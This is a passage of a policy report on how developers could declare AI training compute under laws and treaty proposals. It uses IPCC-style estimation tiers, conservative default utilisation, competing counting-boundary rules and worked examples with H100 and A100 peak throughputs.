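# Tiered methods and conservative default factors for declaring AI training compute

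## Compute declarations and the tiers used in greenhouse gas inventories

A compute declaration is a developer's statement of how many arithmetic operations were used to make an AI model. Several laws impose duties based on that number, and some proposals for an AI treaty would forbid training above a set limit. Some developers keep detailed logs of every training run, while others have little more than a bill for rented chips, so whoever writes the rules has to decide what each may report.

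Countries that report their greenhouse gas emissions face much the same difficulty and handle it with tiers of estimation methods, ranging from a simple multiplication to detailed models and measurement. A similar system for AI would let a developer without metered data multiply its chip-hours by the chips' top speed, assuming they always ran at that speed. A developer with better records could report a more exact figure, which would usually be lower.

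As of December 2026, no law or treaty appears to have adopted such a tiered system for declaring compute, and no published proposal for one has been found. Its parts exist separately in EU guidance on AI, which has formulas, in emissions rules, which have tiers and conservative defaults, and in research on verification, which has ideas about logs and audits.

### What training compute is

To train a model, a developer passes large amounts of data through it and keeps adjusting its parameters, the stored numbers that determine what it does. This is all done through arithmetic, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations counted towards making a model under a stated counting rule. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication. Hardware speed is given in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second.

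Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a small example with the A100, an Nvidia chip for AI work. Its peak throughput, meaning the highest rate a chip can reach at a given number format as its maker specifies, is 312 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip running for a week performs

312 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 604,800 s ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

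By the same arithmetic, one A100 reaches about 10^22 FLOP in a year, and a thousand reach about 10^25. Hardware-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours the developer assigned each one to the work, so a thousand chips assigned for a year amount to 8.76 million hardware-hours.

The example assumes that the chip runs at its peak all week, but real chips spend time waiting for data, for results from other chips, and for someone to restart a failed run. Utilisation is the number of counted operations divided by the number the chips could have done at peak throughput in the same time. At 50% utilisation, the week in the example yields only 0.94 × 10^20 FLOP. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) assumed 50% when it estimated the compute used for two models from the chip-hours on their model cards. A developer with a cloud bill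 knows its hardware-hours and can look up the peak throughput, so utilisation is the number it is most likely to lack.

### Why regulators count operations, and where they draw the line

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available measure for a first sorting of models. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. A developer can easily estimate training compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing proprietary details. Training compute also rises with spending, so a high threshold (the amount at which a duty or prohibition begins) mostly leaves small developers alone.

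They do not think training compute measures risk well. Some models trained with a lot of compute may be harmless while some small ones may be harmful, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. They would therefore use a compute threshold to decide which models regulators look at, and base most decisions about safety measures on closer tests of the model.

One of their remarks is an argument against any elaborate reporting rules. The compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so they thought the exact details of how to measure it were "not critical". This seems right for a developer at the frontier, because a factor of two is six months' growth and such a developer will exceed the threshold either way. It seems much less right for a developer close to a threshold, especially if crossing it means a ban.

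The EU has two training compute thresholds. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can, for example, generate language. The more important threshold is 10^25 FLOP, above which the AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. So did a 2023 US executive order, which a later order revoked in January 2025.

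The treaty proposals vary much more widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for verifying them, and finds compute thresholds in four, all from 2025: a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a plan for a global "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

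| Rule or proposal | Status | Training compute | What begins above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | 10^23 FLOP | Basic duties of providers (indicative criterion) |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | In force | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of high impact capabilities, further duties |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 operations | Duties of frontier developers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Duties of large frontier developers |
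| Scher and colleagues | Proposal | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues | Proposal | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Proposal | 10^25 FLOP | Prohibition |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Proposals | 10^25 FLOP | Licensing |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Proposals | 10^27 FLOP | Prohibition |

Some of these proposals also limit the speed of a computing cluster, measured in FLOP/s. A declaration of total training compute would not show whether a cluster complies with those limits. Scher and colleagues also propose a separate ban on post-training, the further training of an existing model, with a threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

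The lowest figure in the table is the compute of one A100 running at full capacity for a year, and the highest is that of a hundred thousand A100s. The choice of threshold affects what records a reporting scheme can rely on. At 10^26 the declarants are a few very large companies, which can afford good records, but a threshold of 10^22 would also cover university groups and small firms, many of which would probably have only hardware-hours to go on.

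Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the EU, US and UK approaches and found that all of them rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical mechanism to verify them. A graded scheme needs at least a declarant, who reports the training compute, and a reviewer, the expert body that checks the report.

### One source of emissions through three tiers

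The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, publishes the guidelines by which countries compile their emissions inventories. As Rypdal, Paciornik and colleagues explain in *Introduction to the 2006 Guidelines* (2006), the most common simple method multiplies two numbers:

emissions = activity data × emission factor.

Activity data describe how much of an activity people do, such as how much fuel they burn. The emission factor is the amount of gas emitted per unit of that activity. A tier is a level of complexity in the method, and there are usually three. Tier 1 combines readily available statistics with default factors from the guidelines, so any country should be able to use it. Tier 2 is intermediate and often replaces the defaults with a country's own data. Tier 3 has the most demanding data requirements and typically relies on detailed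 models or direct measurement.

Methane from cattle digestion is a good example because all three tiers can be used to estimate emissions from the same herd. The example below uses an imaginary herd of 1,000 dairy cows and follows the methods in *Estimating emissions from enteric fermentation* from CCAFS, an international research programme on climate change, agriculture and food security.

At tier 1, the inventory compiler needs only the number of cows. If the default factor is 100 kg of methane per cow per year, a herd of 1,000 cows emits 100 tonnes a year.

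At tier 2 the compiler works out the factor from what the animals eat:

EF = GE × (Ym / 100) × 365 / 55.65.

Here EF is the emission factor in kilograms of methane per cow per year, GE is the energy in a cow's daily feed in megajoules, Ym is the percentage of that energy the cow turns into methane, and 55.65 is the energy content of a kilogram of methane in megajoules. With a GE of 250 and a Ym of 6.5, EF is about 107 kg and the herd emits 107 tonnes. The extra work is in finding GE, which requires data on weight, milk yield and feed digestibility, among other things. The compiler needs these data separately for mature dairy cows, other adults and growing cattle.

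Tier 3 methods account for the biology in more detail. The Netherlands, for example, uses a mechanistic model of digestion for its dairy cattle. Many tier 3 estimates come from direct experiments, and CCAFS advises that the methods go through wide international peer review.

Suppose the farmers change the feed and Ym drops to 5.5. The tier 2 estimate falls to 90 tonnes, but the tier 1 estimate stays at 100 because the head count is the same. At tier 1, a country can lower its reported emissions only by keeping fewer animals. Similarly, a developer who declares compute using a default factor could lower the declared figure only by using fewer hardware-hours or slower chips, however much its chips had idled.

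Higher tiers are generally more accurate and cost more. *Promoting accuracy in GHG inventories through use of higher-tier methods* (Hanle and Alcobé, 2023), a guide for developing countries, describes the IPCC's decision tree for choosing between them. The compiler first asks whether the source is a "key category". On the simpler of two quantitative tests, key categories are the largest sources that together make up 95% of the national total. If the source is one of these, the compiler asks whether the data for a higher tier exist or could be collected without seriously draining resources from other key categories. If neither is true, the country uses a simpler method and documents why. Hanle and Alcobé consider the tier 1 estimate useful even after a country has moved to a higher tier, because the two estimates can be compared. A gap between them is not necessarily an error, but the country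 should understand its cause.

### Typical defaults and deliberately high ones

IPCC defaults aim at a typical value. For fuel combustion gases other than carbon dioxide, the GHG Management Institute's *Non-CO2 Emissions* training material describes tier 1 as the quantity of fuel multiplied by an average emission factor, assuming average combustion technology. Rypdal and colleagues define good practice as an inventory with "neither over- nor under-estimates so far as can be judged", and this aim is the same at every tier. A country that stays on tier 1 accepts more uncertainty but generally does not add a safety margin.

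The scheme for compute would take its tiers from the IPCC but, unlike the IPCC, would deliberately use a conservative default factor. A default factor is a fixed value in the rules that stands in for something the declarant has not measured, and a conservative one makes an error more likely to overstate the declared compute than to understate it. The most conservative default for utilisation is 100%, since a chip cannot exceed its peak performance. This kind of caution comes from other parts of climate policy, such as the adjustments that reviewers could make to faulty inventories under the Kyoto Protocol.

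The difference is reasonable. Governments add inventories together and track them over time, so a bias in either direction would mislead them. A compute threshold is either met or not, and the two possible errors have different consequences. A declarant that overstates its compute may take on duties that were not meant for it, while one that understates may cause regulators to miss a model they wanted to see. A high default is easy to defend where the only duty is to notify an authority, because overstatement then does little harm, but it could stop a lawful project where crossing the threshold is prohibited.

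Llopis-Garcia (2026), in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, mixes the two kinds of default in a method for estimating the emissions from AI services that a company buys. The method covers inference, the running of finished models, so it gives no figure for training compute. Its tiers are numbered as the IPCC's are, and the company chooses one for each service according to the data it has, so a single inventory can contain several tiers. A company that knows only its spending uses tier 1. One that can count messages or user accounts uses tier 2b, and one with exact counts of tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, uses tier 2a. Tier 3 is for a supplier's own carbon report, but nothing qualifies yet because no major provider offers customers an independently assured one.

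If the buyer does not know which region serves its requests, Llopis-Garcia applies the world average, a typical value of the kind the IPCC uses. If the buyer cannot match the model to a known class, the method assigns the class with the highest emissions, and the buyer must flag the service and disclose how much of its activity was estimated this way. The closest parallel to compute declarations is the treatment of reserved chips. The buyer counts every hour in its contract at the power the chip draws while serving requests, even if the chip sat idle.

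The lowest tier in this method also shows that a crude estimate can be high without being designed to be conservative. The spending-based figure is 1.7 to 12.3 times the physical estimate for the same purchase, after correction for inflation, but Llopis-Garcia warns that it is not an upper bound. The figure is high because the underlying factor describes a whole economic sector before the AI boom. A default of 100% utilisation has a firmer basis because it relies on a physical limit of the chip, provided that the declarant uses the correct hardware-hours and peak throughput.

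### Three ways to declare training compute

The EU already has formulas for two of the three methods. The European Commission's hardware-based approach is to multiply the number of chips, the duration in seconds, the peak throughput and the utilisation. In its architecture-based approach, a provider counts operations from the model's design. For some large dense language models, which use every parameter to process every token, this comes to roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. By this formula, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

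Providers may use either approach, or another one, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. The Commission sets no default for utilisation, so providers enter the figure they achieved or expect to achieve. Here the EU aims for accuracy, as the IPCC does. The table below arranges the methods as tiers, although the Commission does not rank them.

| Method | Data the declarant needs | Formula | Evidence for the reviewer |
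|---|---|---|---|
| Default method (tier 1) | Number and type of chips, hours assigned to the work | Hardware-hours × 3,600 × peak throughput × default utilisation (100% or another fixed value) | Cloud bills or purchase records, the maker's specifications |
| Calculated method (tier 2) | Size and design of the model, amount of training data | For many dense language models, about 6 × parameters × training tokens | Model configuration, records of the training data |
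| Measured method (tier 3) | Logs of the actual run | Sum of the operations derived from the logs | The logs and an independent party's audit of them |

In the default method, hardware-hours correspond to the activity data, and operations per hardware-hour correspond to the emission factor. The bills needed for tier 1 correspond to the IPCC's readily available statistics. Ansari notes that cloud providers already record chip types and chip-hours for commercial reasons, though no single provider's records cover chips that a developer owns or rents elsewhere. The calculated method fits the analogy less well because it doesn't use chip data and instead calculates how much arithmetic the model's design required, whereas a tier 2 cattle inventory still starts from the animals.

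The choice of tier can determine whether a training run is declared above or below a compute threshold. In one of the Commission's examples, training a language model with a billion parameters took 370,000 hours on H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. At the Commission's assumed utilisation of 50%, the run used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 100%, the total would be 1.3 × 10^24, which is above the level at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. A developer with only a bill would then have to declare a prohibited run, while a developer with good logs might be able to show that the same run was permissible.

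All three methods depend on first setting a counting boundary, the rule that determines which activities and hardware belong in the total.

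## Fixing which work and which hardware are counted

The counting boundary comes before the default factor because the default applies only to the hours a declarant enters. Assuming 100% utilisation overstates the compute used in those hours, but work outside the boundary still counts as zero.

Suppose a share f of a project's operations falls inside the boundary. If the chips' true utilisation is u throughout and the rules set a default of d, then

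declared compute ÷ compute of the whole project = f × d / u.

If the default utilisation is 100% and the true utilisation is 50%, the declared figure is twice the compute used for the counted work, so it covers the whole project only if at least half of the work is inside the boundary. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put utilisation in language model training between 20% and 60% in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). A default of 100% therefore inflates the figure by a factor of 1.7 to 5, and leaving four fifths of the work outside the boundary would cancel even a fivefold overstatement.

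Researchers often leave out whole stages for good reasons. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) lists 16.42 GPU-hours as the training compute of one student and states that this excludes preparing the teacher. That is fine for comparing students, but if a compute declaration used this figure, the teacher's preparation would add nothing to the total, even with the highest possible default factor.

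### Four sets of rules

The oldest of the four documents compared here is the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2024), in which this association of large AI developers set out how its members might count training compute. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* in July 2025. They are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The JRC study contains outside experts' advice to the Commission, which followed only some of it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier wrote *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) mainly to close loopholes, without a particular law in mind.

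The European Commission defines which compute counts differently for two thresholds. For the 10^23 threshold, a provider counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The comparison below uses the cumulative rule.

Erben and colleagues count an activity if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Casper and colleagues count everything the developer spends upstream of the finished system, except free, openly available resources and work done only to reduce risks to society.

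| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues (JRC) | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | No rule | In, including discarded samples, unless the data are public | Out if other models could reuse the data | In, including discarded samples |
| Training a teacher model | No rule | Out | Out if the teacher stays fixed | In, unless the teacher is a free open model |
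| Running the teacher while the student trains | No rule | In | In | In |
| Reward models | No rule | Training out, running in | Training out if the model stays fixed, running in if tied to the model in training | In |
| Abandoned branches | Out | Out | Out | In |
| Recomputed activations | Out | Out | No separate rule | In |
| Merged models | In, if the developer trains the combination further | In | Shared base once, plus each model's own training | In |
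| Number format | All operations equal | All operations equal | All operations equal | No rule |

Some entries follow from a general principle because the document has no specific rule. These are the entries for running teacher models and reward models under the Commission's guidelines, and for discarded samples, reward models and merged models in the last column.

### Teachers, synthetic data and reward models

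The largest disagreement is about distillation. Epoch AI, a research group, divides the compute used in distillation into three parts: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce the outputs that the student imitates. Training the student can take very little compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

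Casper and colleagues want to count the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which has a widely quoted training budget of $6 million. It was partly distilled from DeepSeek-R1, another of the developer's models, and the budget doesn't include R1's training. A rule that left out teachers' training would let a developer use most of its compute on a model it never declares, then release a student that took little compute to train.

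The main argument against counting all of a teacher's training compute towards its student is about attribution. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to work out how much of that compute ends up as capability in the student. Also, if ten students learn from one teacher, full counting includes the teacher's compute in ten declarations.

The Commission seems to have changed its position. Casper and colleagues cite its draft guidelines as support for counting the compute used to train teacher models, but the final text excludes it. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two versions, also notes that the final one added examples of activities that providers may leave out. The guidelines may still close part of the gap, because they treat everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A student model distilled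 in-house might then come under the duties that already apply to its teacher, although the Commission does not say so explicitly.

I expect a treaty that prohibits training above a threshold would need to count the teacher's training compute, at least where the same developer trained both the teacher and the student. The case for counting it is weaker under a duty to notify, since a teacher above the threshold should require its own notification.

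The documents split along different lines on synthetic data, meaning training data that a model generates. The AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward cumulative compute. The European Commission adds that if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed them all to find the best 10. Public synthetic data are exempt, since a developer may be unable to tell them from other public data.

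Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, though they acknowledge that the Act points toward counting it. They compare such data to human-written text, which a developer can store and use for many models. They also object that the compute per sample varies, because one developer may keep one answer in ten while another keeps one in a hundred. This is a problem for a reviewer who has only the finished dataset, but a developer that generated the data on its own chips has the chip-hours for the whole job, including the samples it discarded.

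Generating training data can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 model took about 25% as much compute as its pre-training, and calls this a relatively extreme case. For AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing itself, Erben and colleagues' figures are about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to find each move and about 10^11 to train on it, so more than 99% of the compute went into generating data. Their test does count this compute, because the useful moves depended on what the program could do at that moment.

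Reward models score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and feedback. The Commission excludes the compute for training them, but running them contributes directly to the new model. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) applied the EU's hardware formula to a model built by Thomson Reuters and counted 32 chips that only ran judge models. Those chips account for about 2.6 × 10^22 of the model's 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or nearly 6%.

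### Abandoned branches, recomputation and inherited weights

Developers try many versions of a model and abandon most of them. The Frontier Model Forum leaves the abandoned versions out of the compute count because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues regard them as contributions to the field, like lessons from earlier published work. The European Commission similarly excludes compute that helps only through what people learn from it.

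Casper and colleagues count the branches because a developer could otherwise hide a substantial part of its development. They concede that basic research is a grey area, because a company's research is never completely separate from its products. In my view, excluding failed runs is right in principle, but it relies on the developer to say which runs failed.

Training a model produces intermediate results called activations, which are used again to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them later. The Frontier Model Forum excludes this recomputation because it saves memory without making the model more capable. That is a good argument if compute is meant to be a proxy for capability. Casper and colleagues prefer to count every operation the hardware performed, including multiplications by zero.

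They also disagree with the JRC study about safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt work such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developer can justify that it does not also add capability. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety techniques because they are often hard to separate from techniques that improve capabilities.

The compute declared for a model built from other models can differ tenfold depending on the counting rule. If a developer uses ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, as the starting parts of one larger model, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest part, giving 10^25 FLOP, although they admit that someone could hide compute this way. The European Commission includes the training compute behind any existing weights that a developer builds in, which would give 10^26 FLOP.

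The Thomson calculation shows how much inherited weights can matter. Chen and colleagues started from an open model, Qwen3.5-397B, which uses 17 billion parameters for each token, and their breakdown omits its original training. If that training used 30 trillion tokens (an assumption for illustration), it took about 6 × 17 × 10^9 × 30 × 10^12 ≈ 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times everything in the breakdown. There are grounds for leaving it out, since Casper and colleagues' rules exempt free open models, and the European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. The breakdown also omits data generation, though the developers rephrased some of their training data.

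Number format is a smaller problem. At the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only slightly better than one trained with 16-bit numbers, according to Erben and colleagues, so it makes sense to count both equally. The format still affects the default method through peak throughput, because a chip typically does twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long.

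### One project under four rules

A hypothetical developer trains its own teacher model, uses it to generate private data, and then trains a student model for release. The final run takes 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer also recomputes all activations, which adds one more forward pass (the model's calculation of its output). A forward pass is about a third of the arithmetic in a normal training step, or 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP here. The other amounts are assumptions. Figures below are in units of 10^24 FLOP, and an item counts as zero if a document has no rule for it.

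| Activity | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Recomputed activations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Private synthetic data, nine tenths of it discarded | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Teacher scoring the student's answers during training | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Training the teacher | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
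| Training a reward model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Abandoned branches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **6.0** | **6.5** | **8.0** | **20.7** |

The widest total is almost three and a half times the narrowest, and only the widest exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The operation counts in the table are exact, so none of this difference comes from estimation. If the chips ran at 50% utilisation, a default of 100% would raise the narrowest total to 12.0, still far below the widest total of 20.7.

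Small changes in circumstances also change the totals. If the teacher were another company's free open model, the last total would fall to 12.7. If the developer published its synthetic data, the Commission's total would fall to 6.5, even though the work done would be the same. Casper and colleagues anticipate such releases and suggest that regulators might still count a resource the developer itself released within, say, the previous six months.

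### Why the default method suits a wide boundary

A developer with only a cloud bill cannot apply most of these exclusions. Recomputation runs on the same chips as the rest of the training, often within the same second, so the bill does not list it separately. An abandoned branch is a separate job, but the developer needs a record of which job ran when to exclude it.

Counted work is harder to separate from uncounted work when several processes share a GPU, because, as Erben and colleagues point out, current tools cannot measure the utilisation of each process. A developer that had to separate the two would need to run them on different chips, and passing data between the chips might slow the work. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend a definition that avoids excluding specific techniques. This fits poorly with their own exclusions for synthetic data and abandoned branches, but I think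 the advice is sound for hardware-hours.

A workable rule for the default method would be to count all hours assigned to the project, including data generation, failed runs and tests, unless the declarant can show that particular chips did exempt work. The 32 judge chips in the Thomson project would be easy to identify because they had no other task during those stages. Calculated and measured methods could count a narrower range of work because they can separate one activity from another.

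The drawback is that the overstatements from the default method and the wide boundary multiply. In the invented project, using both would give 20.7 × 10^24 / 0.5 ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about five times the exact count under the Commission's rules. A threshold designed for a narrow boundary would catch many more projects under a wide one, so whoever sets the threshold has to decide on the boundary at the same time.

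### Compute bought through another company's interface

Developers also buy model outputs through an online interface, in which case the declarant has no hardware-hours to count. *SERA* (2026) describes a typical case, an existing method in which developers plant bugs in working software and pay for a stronger model to fix them, so that a smaller model can learn from the recorded attempts. Each attempt cost about $0.52 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. The buyer knows the price and the amount of text, but not the model's size or the chips it ran on.

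The Commission's rule on private synthetic data makes no exception for purchased data, and the total must still fall within its 30% margin. Casper and colleagues also count purchased queries, and suggest estimating their compute from context and market prices. Erben and colleagues treat the difficulty of estimating this compute as a reason to keep the definition modest, and do not want rules that treat data generated in-house differently from data bought elsewhere.

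A crude price-based default is possible. Suppose a developer buys 100,000 such attempts for $52,000, and assume that all the money went on H100 chips at $2 an hour. That is 26,000 hardware-hours, or at the peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s

26,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

This estimate is less than 1% of a 10^25 FLOP threshold, so a rough figure is enough for that purpose. But it is more than nine times the 10^22 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring, so the hourly price set in the rules would matter a great deal under their proposal. The true figure could also be higher than the estimate, because a seller may pay less than $2 an hour for its chips or sell below cost. A figure from the seller would be much better. Casper and colleagues propose a separate threshold for development cost as a second safeguard, since an invoice is easy to audit even when the compute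 behind it is uncertain.

Counting purchases as zero would be worse than any of these estimates. Ansari found that independent checks are lacking, and they are also lacking for distillation used to get around a threshold.

### Itemised reports

A reviewer cannot tell from a single total what it includes, wherever the boundary is drawn. Casper and colleagues would require an auditable report with an entry for each distinct activity in data preparation, pre-training, fine-tuning and testing. In each entry, the developer describes the activity and its purpose, explains any reliance on open resources, and justifies any claim that the work served only to reduce risk. The developer also explains its estimates, shows the calculation, and gives the final cost and compute.

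Such a report would let a reviewer recalculate the total under a different boundary, as in the table for the invented project, provided that it lists the amounts for excluded activities. A developer could also use a different tier for each activity, such as logs for the main run and hardware-hours for the data generation. Chen and colleagues already publish something close to this for the larger Thomson model, giving the number of chips, duration, peak throughput and utilisation for each of seven blocks of work. The drawbacks are extra paperwork and the risk of leaks, since an itemised report reveals much more about how a company builds its models than a single total does.

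## Calculating the default from hardware-hours and peak throughput

With a counting boundary in place, a declarant who uses the default method needs only its hardware-hours and a peak throughput. The European Commission writes its hardware-based formula as

C = N × L × H × U,

where C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak throughput and U the utilisation. The default method sets U to 1, so that

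C = hardware-hours × 3,600 × H.

A default factor below 1 would reduce every default total in this section in the same proportion.

Industry guidance from the Frontier Model Forum already accepts a very similar estimate, which multiplies chip-days by the chip's peak operations and has no term for utilisation. The Forum sees this as a way for firms to make a first assessment and narrow down which models need a more precise count.

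### Collecting the hours

The declarant first lists every place where counted work ran, the type and number of chips used, and when the work began and ended. The simplest rule is to count assigned time, from when a chip becomes unavailable for other work until it is released. Cloud companies generally bill this way.

A developer may want to deduct the hours its chips sat idle. This would not make the total too low, because an idle chip performs no operations, but the developer would have to prove the chips were idle with the kind of log that the default method is meant to make unnecessary.

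Restarts usually matter little in a large, well-run cluster. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* reports 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, on 16,384 H100 chips. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures at this rate reduced utilisation by only 1%. A small team that leaves rented chips running over a weekend while it looks for a bug will lose a much larger share of its hours.

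Declarations need a separate rule for spare chips. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's cluster had about 24,000 GPUs, and pre-training used up to 16,000 of them. Declaring the whole cluster for the whole run would have raised the declared hardware-hours by half. A reasonable rule would include spares that the developer reserves for the run and exclude chips that other jobs are free to use.

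If a project uses several types of chip, the European Commission tells providers to average their peak throughputs, weighted by the number of each type. If the number of chips changes, providers apply the formula to each period and add the results. The average gives the correct total only if all the chips run for the same time. Suppose 100 H100s run for 3,000 hours and 100 A100s run for 1,000. At peaks of 989 and 312 trillion FLOP/s, the correct default total is 1.18 × 10^24 FLOP, but multiplying all 400,000 chip-hours by the simple average gives 9.4 × 10^23, which is 21% too low. Calculating a separate total for each chip type at each site and then adding the totals is safer.

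A small declarant would usually have one of three kinds of record:

- **Cloud invoices** show the type of server and the hours. They often count servers, and a typical AI server holds eight GPUs, so a declarant who reads server-hours as chip-hours will understate its compute eightfold.
- **Scheduler records** come from the software that shares out a cluster between users. Slurm, a common scheduler, ties each job to an account and a number of GPUs, as Nvidia's instructions for a training benchmark show. A university group could therefore obtain its hours even if nobody ever sent it a bill.
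- **Purchase records** may be all that a group with its own chips and no scheduler can offer. It would then have to count every chip for the whole period. For 64 A100s over 90 days, this comes to 138,240 hours and 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The following declaration is for an imaginary firm that rented some H100s and borrowed time on a university's A100s, training with 16-bit numbers throughout.

| Site | Record | Hardware-hours | Peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Default total |
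|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Invoice for 4 servers, 8 H100s each, 600 hours | 19,200 | 989 | 6.8 × 10^22 |
| University | Scheduler records for A100s | 15,000 | 312 | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| **Total** | | **34,200** | | **8.5 × 10^22** |

This is just below the European Commission's 10^23 FLOP criterion for general-purpose models. If the firm had misread 2,400 server-hours as chip-hours, it would have declared only 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

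Logs for each chip become unwieldy in the largest clusters because hardware fails so often. Erben and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure about every half hour. They suggest that regulators consider accepting the total running time and the average number of chips taking part, which is as much detail as the default method needs.

### Peaks with and without sparsity

The H100 has at least a dozen published figures for peak throughput, which vary with the number format, the version of the chip, and whether the maker assumes sparsity.

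Sparsity here means a pattern in which half of the model's parameters in each small group are zero, so the chip can skip multiplying by them. Nvidia states that this doubles the performance of standard operations on its Tensor Cores, the parts of the chip that multiply matrices. Its H100 data sheets list the doubled figures. A footnote in one version, Nvidia (2024), reads "Shown with sparsity. Specifications 1/2 lower without sparsity".

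Ordinary training doesn't use this pattern, so the suitable peak is the dense one, which assumes no sparsity. If the firm above had copied the printed 16-bit figure of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, its total would have been 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and it would have concluded that its model met the Commission's criterion.

Mistaking a dense peak for a sparse one is worse for a regulator than the reverse, because it leads to under-declaration. *The Role of High-Performance GPU Resources in Large Language Model Based Radiology* (2025) gives the A100's 16-bit peak as 312 trillion FLOP/s "with sparsity", although this is the dense figure. A declarant who trusted the label and halved the number to get the dense peak would declare half of the correct default total.

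The H100's dense peak for 16-bit numbers is 989 trillion FLOP/s, but Nvidia's data sheet also lists 989 as the sparse peak for TF32, a format with less precision than ordinary 32-bit numbers. A declarant who finds 989 in the TF32 row might well halve it, mistaking the 16-bit dense peak for a sparse one.

The table below gives peaks in trillions of FLOP/s for chips still in use in 2026. The H100 figures come from Nvidia's data sheets, where the dense peak is half the printed figure. The A100's dense peak comes from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI chips. SXM chips sit on a special server board, while PCIe and NVL chips are plug-in cards.

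| Chip | 16-bit, with sparsity | 16-bit, dense | 8-bit, with sparsity | 8-bit, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 SXM | 624 | 312 | no 8-bit floating-point format | no 8-bit floating-point format |
| H100 SXM | 1,979 | 989 | 3,958 | 1,979 |
| H100 PCIe | 1,513 | 756 | 3,026 | 1,513 |
| H100 NVL, one card | 1,671 | 835 | 3,341 | 1,670 |

An invoice that lists only "H100" does not show which row applies, and the SXM version's peak is 31% higher than the PCIe version's. A conservative rule would use the row with the highest peak unless the declarant shows which version it had.

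Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, also computes with 4-bit numbers. On its B200 chip, the 4-bit peak is about twice the 8-bit peak and about four times the 16-bit peak, so the choice of format matters even more.

If a developer does train with the sparse pattern, Erben and colleagues would count only operations on non-zero parameters, but they also advise substituting the corresponding peak, which a declarant could take to mean the doubled figure. The dense peak should still be an upper bound on the multiplications the chip carries out, because the doubling comes from multiplications it skips. The rules should name the dense peak explicitly.

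### Runs that mix number formats

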